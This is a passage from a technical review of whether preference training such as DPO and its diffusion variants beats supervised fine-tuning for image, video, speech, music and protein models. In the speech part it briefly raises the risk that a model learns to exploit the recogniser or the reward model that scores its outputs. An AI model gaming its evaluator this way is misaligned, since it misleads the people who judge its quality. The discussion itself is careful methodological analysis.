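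Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT teaches simple word associations, while the contrast with wrong answers lets a model recognise more complex patterns. The message-sorting results don't support this well. When there are only two possible labels, the right one determines the wrong one, so the rejected label adds no information. Yet DPO raised Llama's score for choosing who should reply from 0.58 to 0.74. That improvement must come from the different loss or the additional training. The researchers ran SFT until the validation error levelled off, so more SFT might not have helped, but they didn't test a second round of it as a control.

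The exam questions are better evidence than the summarisation task that models can learn from errors. The researchers removed the multiple-choice options from the questions and used one of the wrong options as the rejected answer, so the model saw a mistake in DPO that it never saw in SFT. Accuracy rose by 8 points for Llama and 7 for Mistral. In the summarisation task, GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and rated the results, so some of the gain may come from matching GPT-4's style more closely.

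On the infection task, a thousand training steps took 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO, but the extra time did not improve recognition of infections. On the summary task, the same number of steps took 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO.

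## Does contrast with bad outputs help image and video models?

DPO compares the probabilities of two outputs, which a language model can compute token by token. Many image and video generators are diffusion models, which don't give such probabilities. Researchers have adapted DPO to these models by measuring how well the model removes noise from each output instead. Several of their studies include a baseline trained with SFT on only the chosen outputs, which tests whether the rejected images and clips add anything.

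### From probabilities to denoising errors

To train a diffusion model, a program takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random and mixes in random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ is close to 1 at the lowest noise level, where the image is almost clean, and close to 0 at the highest, where it is almost all noise. The network receives the noisy image and the prompt and predicts the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that prediction, $\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t)-\epsilon\|^2$, and SFT on chosen images uses the same loss. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps, often about 50.

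Many chains of intermediate images can end in the same picture, so the picture's probability is a sum over all of them, and that sum takes too much computation to calculate. The probability of a single denoising step is much easier to calculate because the model's distribution for that step is a bell curve centred on its prediction. The log-probability of the step is a constant minus a multiple of the squared error, so a smaller error means a higher probability.

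Wallace and colleagues built Diffusion-DPO on this substitution. For the chosen image, the method compares the trained model's error with that of the reference model:

$$\Delta_w = \|\epsilon_\theta(x_t^w)-\epsilon^w\|^2 - \|\epsilon_{\text{ref}}(x_t^w)-\epsilon^w\|^2$$

The value is negative if the trained model denoises the chosen image better than the reference model does. $\Delta_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected image. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-RPO*, extended the method with the loss

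$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[a_{ij}\,\log\sigma\Big(-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\big(\Delta_{w,i}-\Delta_{l,j}\big)\Big)\Big]$$

The loss falls when the model gets better at denoising the chosen image, worse at denoising the rejected one, or both. Diffusion-DPO compares two images for the same prompt. Relative preference optimisation (RPO) compares every chosen image $i$ in a training batch with every rejected image $j$, and gives each pair a weight $a_{ij}$ that is larger when the two images and their prompts are similar. If RPO keeps only the pairs that share a prompt, it becomes Diffusion-DPO.

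The same idea works for video. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RealDPO*, trained a model that predicts the clean clip instead of the noise, so their $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure errors in reconstructing the clip:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RealDPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(-\beta\,T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\,\big(\Delta_w-\Delta_l\big)\Big)\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of noise levels and $\omega(\lambda_t)$ is a weight for each level. Researchers usually keep this weight constant, in which case the two factors only rescale β.

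As in text, the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms. Suppose the reference model has an error of 0.50 on both images. A trained model with errors of 0.49 on the chosen image and 0.50 on the rejected one then has the same loss as a model with errors of 0.55 and 0.56, even though the second model is worse than the reference at denoising both images.

### The same images help one model and harm another

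Gu and colleagues trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger, more recent SDXL, on Pick-a-Pic V2, a public dataset of people's choices between generated images. They ran SFT and RPO for 2,000 steps each and took their Diffusion-DPO models from Wallace and colleagues. Two of their five measures, ImageReward and HPS, appear below. Both are reward models trained on human preferences, and higher scores are better.

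| Training | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, HPS | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 26.93 | 0.81 | 27.90 |
| SFT | 0.68 | 27.88 | 0.69 | 27.56 |
| DPO | 0.30 | 27.23 | 1.05 | 28.08 |
| RPO | 0.34 | 27.37 | 1.05 | 28.66 |

On these prompts, SFT gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 its best result on all five measures but lowered SDXL's score on all five. DPO and RPO improved both models. The gains were less consistent on a second set of prompts, where DPO raised SDXL's ImageReward score from 0.67 to 1.03 but slightly lowered its HPS score.

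Gu and colleagues attribute this difference to the quality of the training images. Pick-a-Pic's images come from an early version of SDXL and the Dreamlike model. They are much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5's images but worse than the finished SDXL's, so imitating them improves Stable Diffusion 1.5 and makes SDXL worse. Geng and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained language models on weaker models' answers.

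So the rejected images helped with SDXL but not obviously with Stable Diffusion 1.5, where SFT did better. Gu and colleagues claim in their abstract that RPO outperformed SFT on both models, but their table contradicts this for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

They also doubt that reward models are a good test, because the scores vary so little between images that people would find quite different. They therefore tried teaching the models a visual style instead. For each of three styles (Van Gogh, pencil sketch and winter), they used an image-editing model to restyle 10,000 pictures. The restyled picture was the chosen output and an unedited one was the rejected output. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance, averaged over the three styles. It measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of target images, so lower is better.

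| Training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 22.1 |
| DPO | 63.3 | 129.6 |
| RPO | 35.0 | 81.0 |
| SFT, then more SFT | 16.9 | 28.0 |
| SFT, then DPO | 32.9 | 23.0 |
| SFT, then RPO | 15.1 | 16.6 |

Preference training alone worked poorly for teaching a model a style it didn't already use, much as it did for teaching a base language model to show its working. RPO applied after SFT gave the best results for every style and both models. More SFT helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 a little but made SDXL worse on average, so the extra training alone doesn't explain RPO's advantage.

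Plain DPO after SFT tended to exaggerate, adding too much green to the Van Gogh backgrounds and covering the subjects of winter scenes with snowflakes. The language model that learned to prefer three bold headings to two exaggerated in a similar way when it wrote 81.

RPO avoided the problem by comparing each chosen picture with many rejected ones. The distance for the Van Gogh style was 32.0 when Gu and colleagues concentrated the weight on the most similar pictures, and fell to 13.3 when they spread it almost evenly over the batch. In this dataset, all the chosen pictures have the style and none of the rejected ones do, so even unrelated pictures make useful comparisons. For general preferences, which depend more on the prompt, concentrating the weight worked slightly better. However, Gu and colleagues used the training prompts and compared the generated images with the training images,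 so the distances measure how well a model fits its data, not how well it applies the style to new subjects.

### Real clips as the chosen outputs

Annotators can struggle to pick the better video when every generated clip is bad. Cheng and colleagues show an example with three clips from CogVideoX-5B, an open video model, in which people's limbs all move badly. They therefore use a real clip as the chosen output. The rejected outputs are three clips that the model generates from the real clip's caption, each starting from different noise. This is close to SPIN, which uses demonstrations as the chosen outputs and a language model's own answers as the rejected ones.

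The real clips show everyday actions such as eating, walking and shaking hands. Ten people judged the results on 18 test cases. Cheng and colleagues also used Qwen2-VL, a language model that accepts video input, to answer questions about the same clips. LiFT and VideoAlign are earlier methods that train on generated clips using a reward model.

| Training | People, overall | People, motion | Qwen2-VL, motion | Qwen2-VL, human figures |
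|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 65.6 | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| SFT on the real clips | 58.2 | 59.1 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| LiFT | 67.3 | 65.0 | 92.0 | 91.7 |
| VideoAlign | 61.0 | 57.2 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| RealDPO | 73.3 | 71.0 | 91.7 | 94.1 |

The human scores clearly favour RealDPO, but it isn't certain whether they are win rates or ratings. The caption describes win rates calculated from rankings, whereas the appendix describes ratings from 1 to 5. They are more likely ratings expressed as a percentage of the maximum, because the overall scores average 65% and win rates among five models would normally average 50%. If so, the average rating was about 3.7 out of 5 for RealDPO, 3.3 for the untuned model and 2.9 for SFT.

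The automatic scores are nearly tied. On a separate set of prompts from VBench, a standard video benchmark, Qwen2-VL's motion scores were 89.5 for RealDPO, 89.9 for the untuned model and 90.0 for SFT. Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges can check whether a clip matches its description but can't assess human movement properly. That may be true, but then the case for RealDPO depends on ten people's opinions of 18 scenes.

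If those opinions are right, poor examples can't explain why SFT failed here. Real footage is better than anything CogVideoX generates, yet training on it made the model's clips worse. Cheng and colleagues blame overfitting, since SFT treats a small dataset as the only correct answer and gives no information about where the model's errors come from. They also write that SFT typically needs more data than RealDPO to do well, but they didn't test this, because they trained both methods on the same dataset at one size. Testing it would require training both on several amounts of data to see whether SFT catches up.

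In *Reg-DPO*, Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) directly compared real clips with human labels. They generated short videos of people with several models, and at least three annotators scored each video from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Annotators needed about 20 seconds for a five-second video, and labelling 9,788 pairs took about ten days. In most pairs, the average scores differed by at least one point. But only 1,068 pairs (10.9%) had a gap of at least two points and a chosen video scoring at least 4, the researchers' standard for high quality.

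Their human-labelled dataset contains 4,932 pairs, including all 3,250 with a gap of two points or more and a random selection of weaker pairs with a gap of one. Their other dataset has the same number of pairs, each matching one of 996 real clips with a clip that one of five video models generated from the same opening frame and description. They trained Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video model, on each dataset with DPO. Evaluators then compared clips from the resulting models on about 500 test cases.

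| DPO on real against generated clips, compared with | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 278 | 75 | 141 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | 217 | 183 | 95 |
| DPO on both datasets together | 240 | 110 | 142 |

Adding the human-labelled pairs to the real clips made the results worse, even though it doubled the amount of data. One reason could be that the chosen video in many of those pairs is mediocre. Pan and colleagues found with language models that the quality of the chosen output matters most. Du and colleagues didn't train a model on the 1,068 best pairs alone, so a small, carefully labelled dataset might still work about as well as real clips.

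About four-fifths of the rejected clips in the real-clip dataset came from models other than Wan2.1, so the gain didn't depend on showing the model mostly its own errors. But real clips also differ from generated ones in ways that may have little to do with quality, such as camera noise or colour. A model could learn these differences too, as language models do when the chosen and rejected answers come from different sources.

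### What "no annotation" leaves out

Du and colleagues describe their pairs as free of any external annotation, and Cheng and colleagues need no reward model. Both methods still require someone to find good videos, although no one has to compare them in pairs.

Cheng and colleagues collected their footage from Pexels, a stock-video site, partly by downloading it manually. Qwen2-VL removed poor or irrelevant clips, and human annotators then checked that each remaining clip showed the intended action correctly. The researchers also cut the footage so that each clip contained a single action that a caption could describe, and another model wrote the captions.

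Du and colleagues narrowed about 5,000 clips of people from public datasets to 996 for training and 495 for testing. They discarded clips with static frames, frequent cuts, visual effects or too much text, then cropped and resampled the rest to match Wan2.1's output format. For a broader dataset, they reduced about 20,000 clips to roughly 12,500. They warn that training can easily collapse if the chosen clips are poor or in the wrong format.

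The real clips are demonstrations, and like other demonstrations they must be selected. These methods save the work of comparing outputs, which is considerable for video. A developer who wants a video model to draw in an unusual style, or to show things nobody has filmed, may have no suitable real clips and would still need another source of good examples.

### When the model gets worse at both

In diffusion models, likelihood displacement can appear as larger errors on both the chosen and the rejected output, with visible effects. When Du and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with plain DPO, its clips were fairly clear after 600 steps, had a mosaic-like grid over them by 2,000, and were worse by 6,000. The errors on chosen and rejected clips had both risen sharply.

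Part of the trouble is that very small changes in the errors can sharply reduce the loss. Du and colleagues set β to 500, so a gap of just 0.006 between $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ raises the predicted chance of the correct preference from 50% to 95%. They argue that the model produces this gap in the quickest way available, and that nothing in the loss prevents this from making the videos worse. Training all the model's parameters often caused severe collapse, so they instead used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters.

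Their remedy, Reg-DPO, adds an SFT term to the loss, like the one that Pang and colleagues used for maths:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Reg-DPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + r\,\|y^w - y_\theta(x_t^w)\|^2$$

Here $y^w$ is the correct prediction for the chosen clip and $y_\theta(x_t^w)$ is the model's. The weight $r$ changes during training so that the total push towards the chosen clip stays twice as strong as the push away from the rejected one. With this term, clips remained clear after 6,000 steps. Large constant weights did about as well overall on VBench, but the largest reduced the share of clips with substantial movement from 68% to 62%, compared with 67% for the changing weight.

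Du and colleagues then compared Reg-DPO with the untuned model, SFT on the real clips, and plain DPO. Each cell shows how many test clips people judged better, the same and worse in visual quality.

| Training data and task | Against untuned | Against SFT | Against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from an image | 308, 76, 111 | 258, 95, 142 | 262, 104, 129 |
| Varied scenes, from an image | 242, 157, 101 | 203, 173, 124 | 169, 232, 99 |
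| Varied scenes, from text | 297, 91, 112 | 225, 155, 120 | 172, 205, 123 |

Reg-DPO beat SFT in 62 to 65% of comparisons on all three datasets, excluding ties. SFT used the same real clips, so the generated clips evidently helped. This is much stronger evidence than the 18 scenes in the RealDPO study, and it comes from a larger model. But the researchers were again testing their own method, and raters never compared SFT directly with plain DPO.

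VBench suggests one way in which SFT fell short. The table shows the percentage of clips with substantial movement.

| Training data and task | Untuned | SFT | DPO | Reg-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, from an image | 52.1 | 46.9 | 56.8 | 54.3 |
| Varied scenes, from an image | 68.2 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 67.2 |
| Varied scenes, from text | 34.2 | 40.8 | 49.6 | 40.6 |

When the model animated a given image, SFT made nearly static clips more common, and training on pairs largely prevented this. When it was given only text, the untuned model produced little movement, and SFT increased the movement. SFT also increased movement in the RealDPO study, from 10 of the 18 clips to 12, so it doesn't always make video more static.

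Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, found the same instability in image models and dealt with it by weakening the rejected output's influence. Let λ be the strength of the push away from the rejected image. As in language models, this push harms the chosen output only if the inner product of the two gradients is positive. In that case, a training step is safe as long as λ is no larger than the squared length of the chosen image's gradient divided by the inner product:

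$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla_\theta \Delta_w\|^2}{\langle\nabla_\theta \Delta_w,\nabla_\theta \Delta_l\rangle}$$

For example, if the inner product is twice the squared length, the push away from the rejected image must be at most half its normal strength. The guarantee is only approximate because it assumes very small steps. Calculating the limit from the full gradients made training steps about 72% slower, so Fu and colleagues estimate it from the gradients at the model's output, which takes almost no additional time, and add a safety margin.

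The tests of the method, SDPO, used the same two image models and preference data as Gu and colleagues did. The figures are ImageReward scores.

| Training | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| SFT | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| DPO | 0.17 | 1.02 |
| DPO with SDPO | 0.62 | 1.03 |

SFT again helped the older model and harmed the newer one. This isn't a fully independent replication, because Fu and colleagues evaluated published models wherever they could, probably including the DPO models that Gu and colleagues used.

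For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the safeguard brought DPO almost level with SFT. DPO had done badly there even though its chosen images were better than the model's own, seemingly in large part because it pushed the model away from the rejected images. Weakening that push by a constant amount produced about two-thirds of the safeguard's improvement on two other measures. When Fu and colleagues added SDPO to DMPO, a different preference method, the score reached 0.71, slightly above SFT. So for a weak model with good examples, contrast adds little to imitation. For SDXL, where imitation does harm, ordinary DPO already helped and the safeguard made little difference.

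Both of these models are several years old. Fu and colleagues also tried a newer one, Ovis-U1, which has 3.6 billion parameters and can edit images as well as generate them. Training on about 33,000 pairs with plain DPO raised its score on one editing benchmark only from 6.42 to 6.43, while SDPO raised it to 6.60. This shows that pairs can still improve a newer image model, but the experiment didn't include an SFT version, so we can't tell whether imitating the chosen images would have worked as well.

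### Scoring new images during training

All these methods train on fixed sets of pairs. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) describes an on-policy alternative, related to negative-aware fine-tuning for text, that contrasts good and bad images that the model generates during training. It builds the contrast into the ordinary diffusion loss, so it doesn't need to estimate the probability of each image or use the substitution behind Diffusion-DPO.

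*DiffusionNFT* reports that its method is up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to image generation. It also reports that the method outperformed models using classifier-free guidance, a common technique for making images follow their prompts more closely. The efficiency figure is weak evidence about the value of bad examples, because GRPO also trains on outputs with below-average scores. A version of the method trained only on the good images would be a better control.

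On-policy training also needs a way to score each new output. Cheng and colleagues warn that video reward models can keep giving high scores while people see the quality fall, which is one reason they chose real clips. One possible response is to score more qualities. Ma, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence*, built a reward system for LingBot-Video, an open video model intended for robotics. It scores physical plausibility and task success, as well as appearance, consistent motion and how well a clip follows its prompt. But Cheng and colleagues also warn that combining several scores into one can hide a failure on the quality that matters most.

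## What do comparisons in speech, music and protein design show?

Comparing two recordings takes at least as long as playing them, so most preference datasets for sound use an automatic score or assume that a real recording is better than a generated one. Protein designers label their data with laboratory measurements. A clear SFT-on-chosen baseline is harder to find in these fields than in work on images and video.

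### Real speech against generated speech

Many text-to-speech systems are language models whose tokens stand for short stretches of sound. A program called a codec converts recordings into these tokens and back. The model can compute a recording's probability token by token, so DPO works as it does for text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechAlign*, used two models in sequence. One turns text into a coarse layer of tokens, and the other adds seven finer layers, copying a voice from a three-second sample. The finer model learned from the coarse tokens of real recordings, but in use it receives generated ones, which differ enough to cause mistakes. To count the mistakes, a speech recogniser transcribes the result, and the word error rate is

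$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of wrong, missing and extra words and $N$ is the number of words in the text. The rate was 5.9% with real coarse tokens and 7.2% with generated ones.

People can't judge the tokens by reading them, and the researchers thought listening tests would be inconsistent and hard to scale. Instead, they took 50,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, and used the tokens from each recording as the chosen output and the model's own tokens as the rejected one, much as SPIN does with text. As a check, people listened to 100 of the pairs. They preferred the real version in 71% and the generated one in 8%, and called the rest ties.

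The table gives word error rates and scores, up to 1, for how closely the voice matched the sample. VCTK is a dataset of speakers who don't appear in the preference data.

| Training | LibriSpeech errors, % | VCTK errors, % | LibriSpeech voice | VCTK voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, after SFT | 7.2 | 8.8 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| More SFT on the real tokens | 8.0 | 9.8 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| SFT on both kinds, with quality labels | 7.3 | 10.2 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
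| PPO with a reward model | 7.1 | 8.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| DPO, one round | 6.7 | 8.5 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| DPO, three rounds | 6.0 | 7.9 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Further SFT on the same real tokens that DPO used, with matching training settings, increased the errors, so DPO's gain depended on the generated tokens. New recordings can't explain the gain either, because the starting model had already trained on LibriSpeech.

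Including bad examples in SFT didn't reduce the errors. The prompt asked for high-quality speech when the answer was real and low-quality speech when it was generated. However, this SFT run used 20 times DPO's learning rate and six times as many training steps, so the two methods weren't closely matched.

The later rounds of DPO added new rejected tokens from the updated model to those from the previous round. This doubled the number of rejected outputs, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because a single round with 250,000 pairs did no better than one with 50,000. After three rounds, the error rate was close to the 5.9% that the finer model had reached with real tokens, so the coarse model may have had little left to gain, although the two tests weren't identical.

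Listeners confirmed the result by preferring the DPO models to the starting model, with a higher win rate for the third round than for the first. Six people judged each comparison.

### When real recordings make a model worse

In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) tried the same idea on two other speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, with different results. The rejected outputs were the model's own speech. The chosen outputs were either real recordings from LibriTTS (another audiobook dataset) or speech generated by Qwen3-TTS, a stronger model. Besides DPO, they tested anchored preference optimisation (APO-zero) and noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which have separate terms for the chosen and rejected outputs. The figures are word error rates on LibriTTS.

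| Model and chosen speech | Before | DPO | APO-zero | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, real recordings | 3.87 | 4.59 | 3.73 | 3.76 |
| CosyVoice, Qwen3-TTS | 3.87 | 3.27 | 3.32 | 3.62 |
| GPT-SoVITS, real recordings | 9.50 | 18.12 | 11.78 | 9.71 |
| GPT-SoVITS, Qwen3-TTS | 9.50 | 7.54 | 6.73 | 7.20 |

With real recordings, DPO made both models' speech harder to understand and nearly doubled GPT-SoVITS's errors, but all three methods helped both models with synthetic speech.

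One reason may be that a recording loses quality when a codec turns it into the model's tokens. Real recordings lost most of their advantage over CosyVoice's own speech in this conversion. The error rate for Qwen3-TTS rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%, still well below CosyVoice's 4.2%. In *SpeechAlign*, by contrast, real tokens kept a clear advantage. Vu and colleagues report the codec check only for CosyVoice, so it can't be used to explain why GPT-SoVITS suffered most.

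The strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model, β, may matter too. The DPO loss in *SpeechAlign* has no β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, whereas the results above use 0.1. When Vu and colleagues lowered β to 0.01, DPO's error rate for CosyVoice with real recordings rose to 29.8% on LibriTTS and 63.0% on a second test set, while APO-zero and NCA stayed below 4% on both.

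In this experiment, likelihood displacement was a poor guide to whether the speech had become worse. For CosyVoice, DPO lowered the average log-probability of the expert tokens by 0.35 with real recordings and by 0.32 with synthetic speech, so a typical token lost a little over a quarter of its probability in both cases. Yet errors increased in one case and decreased in the other.

Vu and colleagues also tried training in two stages. In the first, each chosen output began with expert tokens and continued with the model's own. In the second, the chosen outputs were entirely expert speech, and the rejected ones were new samples from the partly trained model. When Qwen3-TTS was the expert and training used DPO, the second stage raised CosyVoice's error rate by 1.04 points. Zhang and colleagues, however, had gained from new rejected outputs. Vu and colleagues suggest that rejecting an improved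 model's speech may discourage what it has just learned. But the cause isn't certain, because the second stage also changed the chosen outputs and reset the optimiser.

Two-stage training with real recordings seemed to undo the damage to GPT-SoVITS, but this looks more like an evaluation error than a recovery. Under three of the four losses tested, the model's LibriTTS scores are identical to the untrained model's on all three measures, even though its scores on the other test set changed.

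The main comparison doesn't include SFT on the expert speech. Since Qwen3-TTS made fewer errors than either model, imitating it might also have helped. The study used only automatic measures, so listeners might not hear the same differences.

### Ranking a model's own speech

Developers can avoid the mismatch between real and generated speech by taking both the chosen and the rejected output from the same model. In *Koel-TTS*, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues rank a model's outputs with automatic measures. Vu and colleagues report that in two earlier text-to-speech studies, including *Koel-TTS*, using real recordings as the chosen outputs brought limited gains compared with using ranked model outputs.

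In *SpeechAlign*, Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of real and generated tokens and found that they formed two separate clusters. As with text, a model trained on pairs of real and generated outputs can learn to tell the two groups apart instead of learning what makes an output better. Pairs in which both outputs come from the same model largely avoid this problem.

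That leaves the risk that a model learns to exploit the recogniser. *Align-SLM* (2024) trains models that continue a spoken passage without using text. A recogniser transcribes the continuations, and a language model evaluates them. Listeners rated the trained model's continuations as more meaningful than the pretrained model's and even the original audiobook's, perhaps because the original depended on earlier passages. The researchers also checked the sound with a separate quality predictor, in case the model had learned to produce noise that scored well. These checks support the result, but a comparison with the pretrained model doesn't show what the rejected continuations contributed.

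### Sound effects from altered captions

In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hsu and colleagues (2024) trained Tango, a diffusion model that generates sounds from captions. Their labels come from CLAP, a model that represents sounds and texts as vectors and scores how well they match. Tango generated every clip, including the chosen ones.

The researchers obtained rejected clips in two ways. They generated four clips from the same caption and rejected the three with the lowest scores, and they asked GPT-4 to alter captions and generated clips from the altered versions. For example, "People cheering and race cars racing by" became a crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past. Other alterations changed the order of events. The researchers then removed pairs whose scores were too close or too far apart, which left 15,025. They ran SFT on the chosen clips for one pass, then DPO for four.

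In the table, a higher CLAP score is better. Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) is the audio counterpart of the Fréchet Inception Distance, so lower is better.

| Source of the rejected clips | Pairs | CLAP | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Tango) | 0 | 0.54 | 2.51 |
| Same caption | 5,729 | 0.54 | 2.64 |
| Altered captions | 9,296 | 0.56 | 2.47 |
| Both | 15,025 | 0.57 | 2.69 |

Clips from altered captions improved the match with the text, but clips from the same caption didn't. The chosen clips had almost the same average CLAP score in every group, so the improvement is unlikely to come from the chosen clips being better. Either the mistakes from altered captions were more useful or the larger number of pairs helped.

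Tango 2 as a whole has no baseline trained by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen clips alone. Training one for five passes would show how much of the gain came from selecting Tango's best outputs.

Listeners did notice an improvement. At least four people rated clips for each of 50 captions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.81 to 3.99 for sound quality and from 3.77 to 4.07 for relevance to the caption.

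The relevance ratings and CLAP scores differ on where the model improved most. Majumder and colleagues note that Tango 2's lead in CLAP score grew with the number of events in the caption, which is consistent with training on missing and reordered events. But the relevance rating rose by 0.61 points for captions with one event and by only 0.27 for those with several. The groups were small, but these ratings don't support the claim that the model mainly learned to handle complex captions.

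### Music

MusicRL, an early system described in *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), applied reinforcement learning to a music model, using preference pairs labelled by people. In *MR-FlowDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) wanted to use less human annotation. Their model generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 captions, and programs scored every clip for production quality, musical consistency and how well it matched the caption. The chosen clip in each pair had to score higher than the rejected one on all three measures, and by a large margin on at least one. This produced 90,000 pairs.

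The consistency score came from a model that had learned common patterns in music. Silence and noise could also score highly, so the researchers excluded clips with very high scores. Without that limit, the labels could have taught the model being trained to prefer silence.

The table shows results for the smaller of the two models, which has 400 million parameters. Production quality and enjoyment are automatic predictions of human ratings. Lower values are better for tempo variation and FAD.

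| Version | Production | Enjoyment | Caption match | Tempo variation | FAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 7.08 | 6.50 | 0.29 | 9.09 | 2.70 |
| "OnlySFT" | 6.91 | 6.13 | 0.30 | 10.14 | 3.38 |
| With "reward prompting" | 8.25 | 7.08 | 0.27 | 8.67 | 8.73 |
| MR-FlowDPO | 8.10 | 7.18 | 0.28 | 7.57 | 6.47 |

If "OnlySFT" means SFT on the same chosen clips, it is the right baseline, and SFT made most measures worse while DPO helped. But MR-FlowDPO also uses reward prompting, which adds scores to the caption, such as "Audio quality is 8.24", so that a user can request high ones. If the third row shows reward prompting without DPO, the prompts alone account for all of the improvement in production quality, and the clearest benefit of the preference pairs is a steadier tempo.

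FAD became much worse. For the larger model, with a billion parameters, it rose from 4.96 to 11.26, and the caption-match score fell from 0.29 to 0.27. Yet listeners preferred this model's music to its starting model's, both overall and for quality, musicality and match with the caption. FAD rewards similarity to a set of reference recordings, so a model that produces cleaner sound than those recordings can score worse.

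Newer music models still use DPO. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) compares a model after SFT with the same model after DPO on five automatic scores. All five improved, most only slightly. Predicted musicality rose from 5.64 to 5.75, and the match with the caption rose from 0.416 to 0.447. This shows that adding DPO helped on these measures, but not whether more SFT would have done the same.

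### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns from large collections of these strings and assigns probabilities to new ones. To improve a protein, researchers make many variants and measure a property such as stability, binding strength or fluorescence. *g-DPO* (2025) explains that these measurements naturally define preferences, since brighter fluorescence or lower toxicity is better.

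A laboratory has to test each variant to find out whether it works, so it gets negative examples without extra experiments. Suppose it measures 1,000 variants and 100 of them beat the original protein. SFT on the successes would use only a tenth of the measurements, whereas preference training can compare each success with each of the 900 failures.

A larger number of pairs doesn't mean more measurements, however. With $n$ variants, the number of possible pairs is

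$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 1,000 variants give 499,500 pairs, all from the same 1,000 measurements. The pairs overlap heavily, like those from the InstructGPT rankings, and training on all of them quickly becomes impractical. *g-DPO* groups similar sequences, removes redundant comparisons and concentrates on pairs of close relatives.

Pairs of closely related proteins are informative because the two sequences may differ in only a few amino acids. A model that processes sequences from left to right assigns both the same probabilities up to the first difference, so those terms cancel in the DPO loss and training acts on the mutation and everything after it. But in language models, similar outputs are also the most likely to cause displacement, and the label may be wrong if the two measurements differ by less than the assay's error.

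DPO also discards information about how much better one variant did than the other, so a tiny improvement and a tenfold one produce the same label.

Preference training makes economic sense when the failures come at no extra cost, but that doesn't show that it designs better proteins. *g-DPO* mainly addresses how to make training on so many pairs practical. To measure what the failures add, researchers would need to compare the preference-trained model with one fine-tuned only on the chosen sequences, and test new sequences from both in the laboratory. Showing that the preference-trained model gives known good variants a higher probability would be weaker evidence, because it doesn't show that newly designed proteins work.

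### Which findings recur

In *SpeechAlign*, as in the work on SDXL and video, training the model further to imitate good examples made it worse, while contrasting good examples with the model's own outputs improved it. The music study may show the same pattern, depending on what its SFT version was trained on. The measures disagreed in all the work on sound. For example, FAD worsened for both Tango 2 and MR-FlowDPO even though listeners preferred the results.

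Other findings rest on one study each. Only Zhang and colleagues show speech improving over several rounds of new negative examples, and the two-stage experiment by Vu and colleagues suggests the opposite. The only evidence that altered captions help comes from Tango 2. For proteins, the argument for negative examples is still that they are easy to obtain, not that they did better than SFT in a controlled comparison.

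## Can supervised training learn from errors without preference pairs?

In most of the comparisons so far, the preference method trained on bad outputs and SFT did not, so the methods differed in both data and loss. Bad outputs might be just as useful with a different loss. Several supervised methods test this, either by adding a penalty for bad outputs to the SFT loss or by keeping that loss and marking in the model's input which outputs are bad.

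### Penalising unwanted tokens

Four years before DPO, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. When one model had to continue a sentence about the languages in a song, it listed French, Spanish and Italian, then wrote "Portuguese" dozens of times. Their loss for the token at position $t$ is

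$$-\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the usual likelihood loss. The second, weighted by α, penalises the model for giving probability to any token in a set $C_t$ of unwanted tokens. A program chooses the set, so nobody has to label anything. In one version, $C_t$ contains every token that has already appeared in the text, except the correct next token. In the other, the model writes a continuation, and the penalty applies to every token in it that is part of a repeated phrase.

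The downward push on an unwanted token's logit is proportional to the token's probability $p$. A token with a probability of 1% receives a push of 0.01, whereas gradient ascent would give it a push of 0.99. The penalty mostly affects errors the model is likely to make, so it largely avoids the squeezing caused by pushing down outputs that are already rare.

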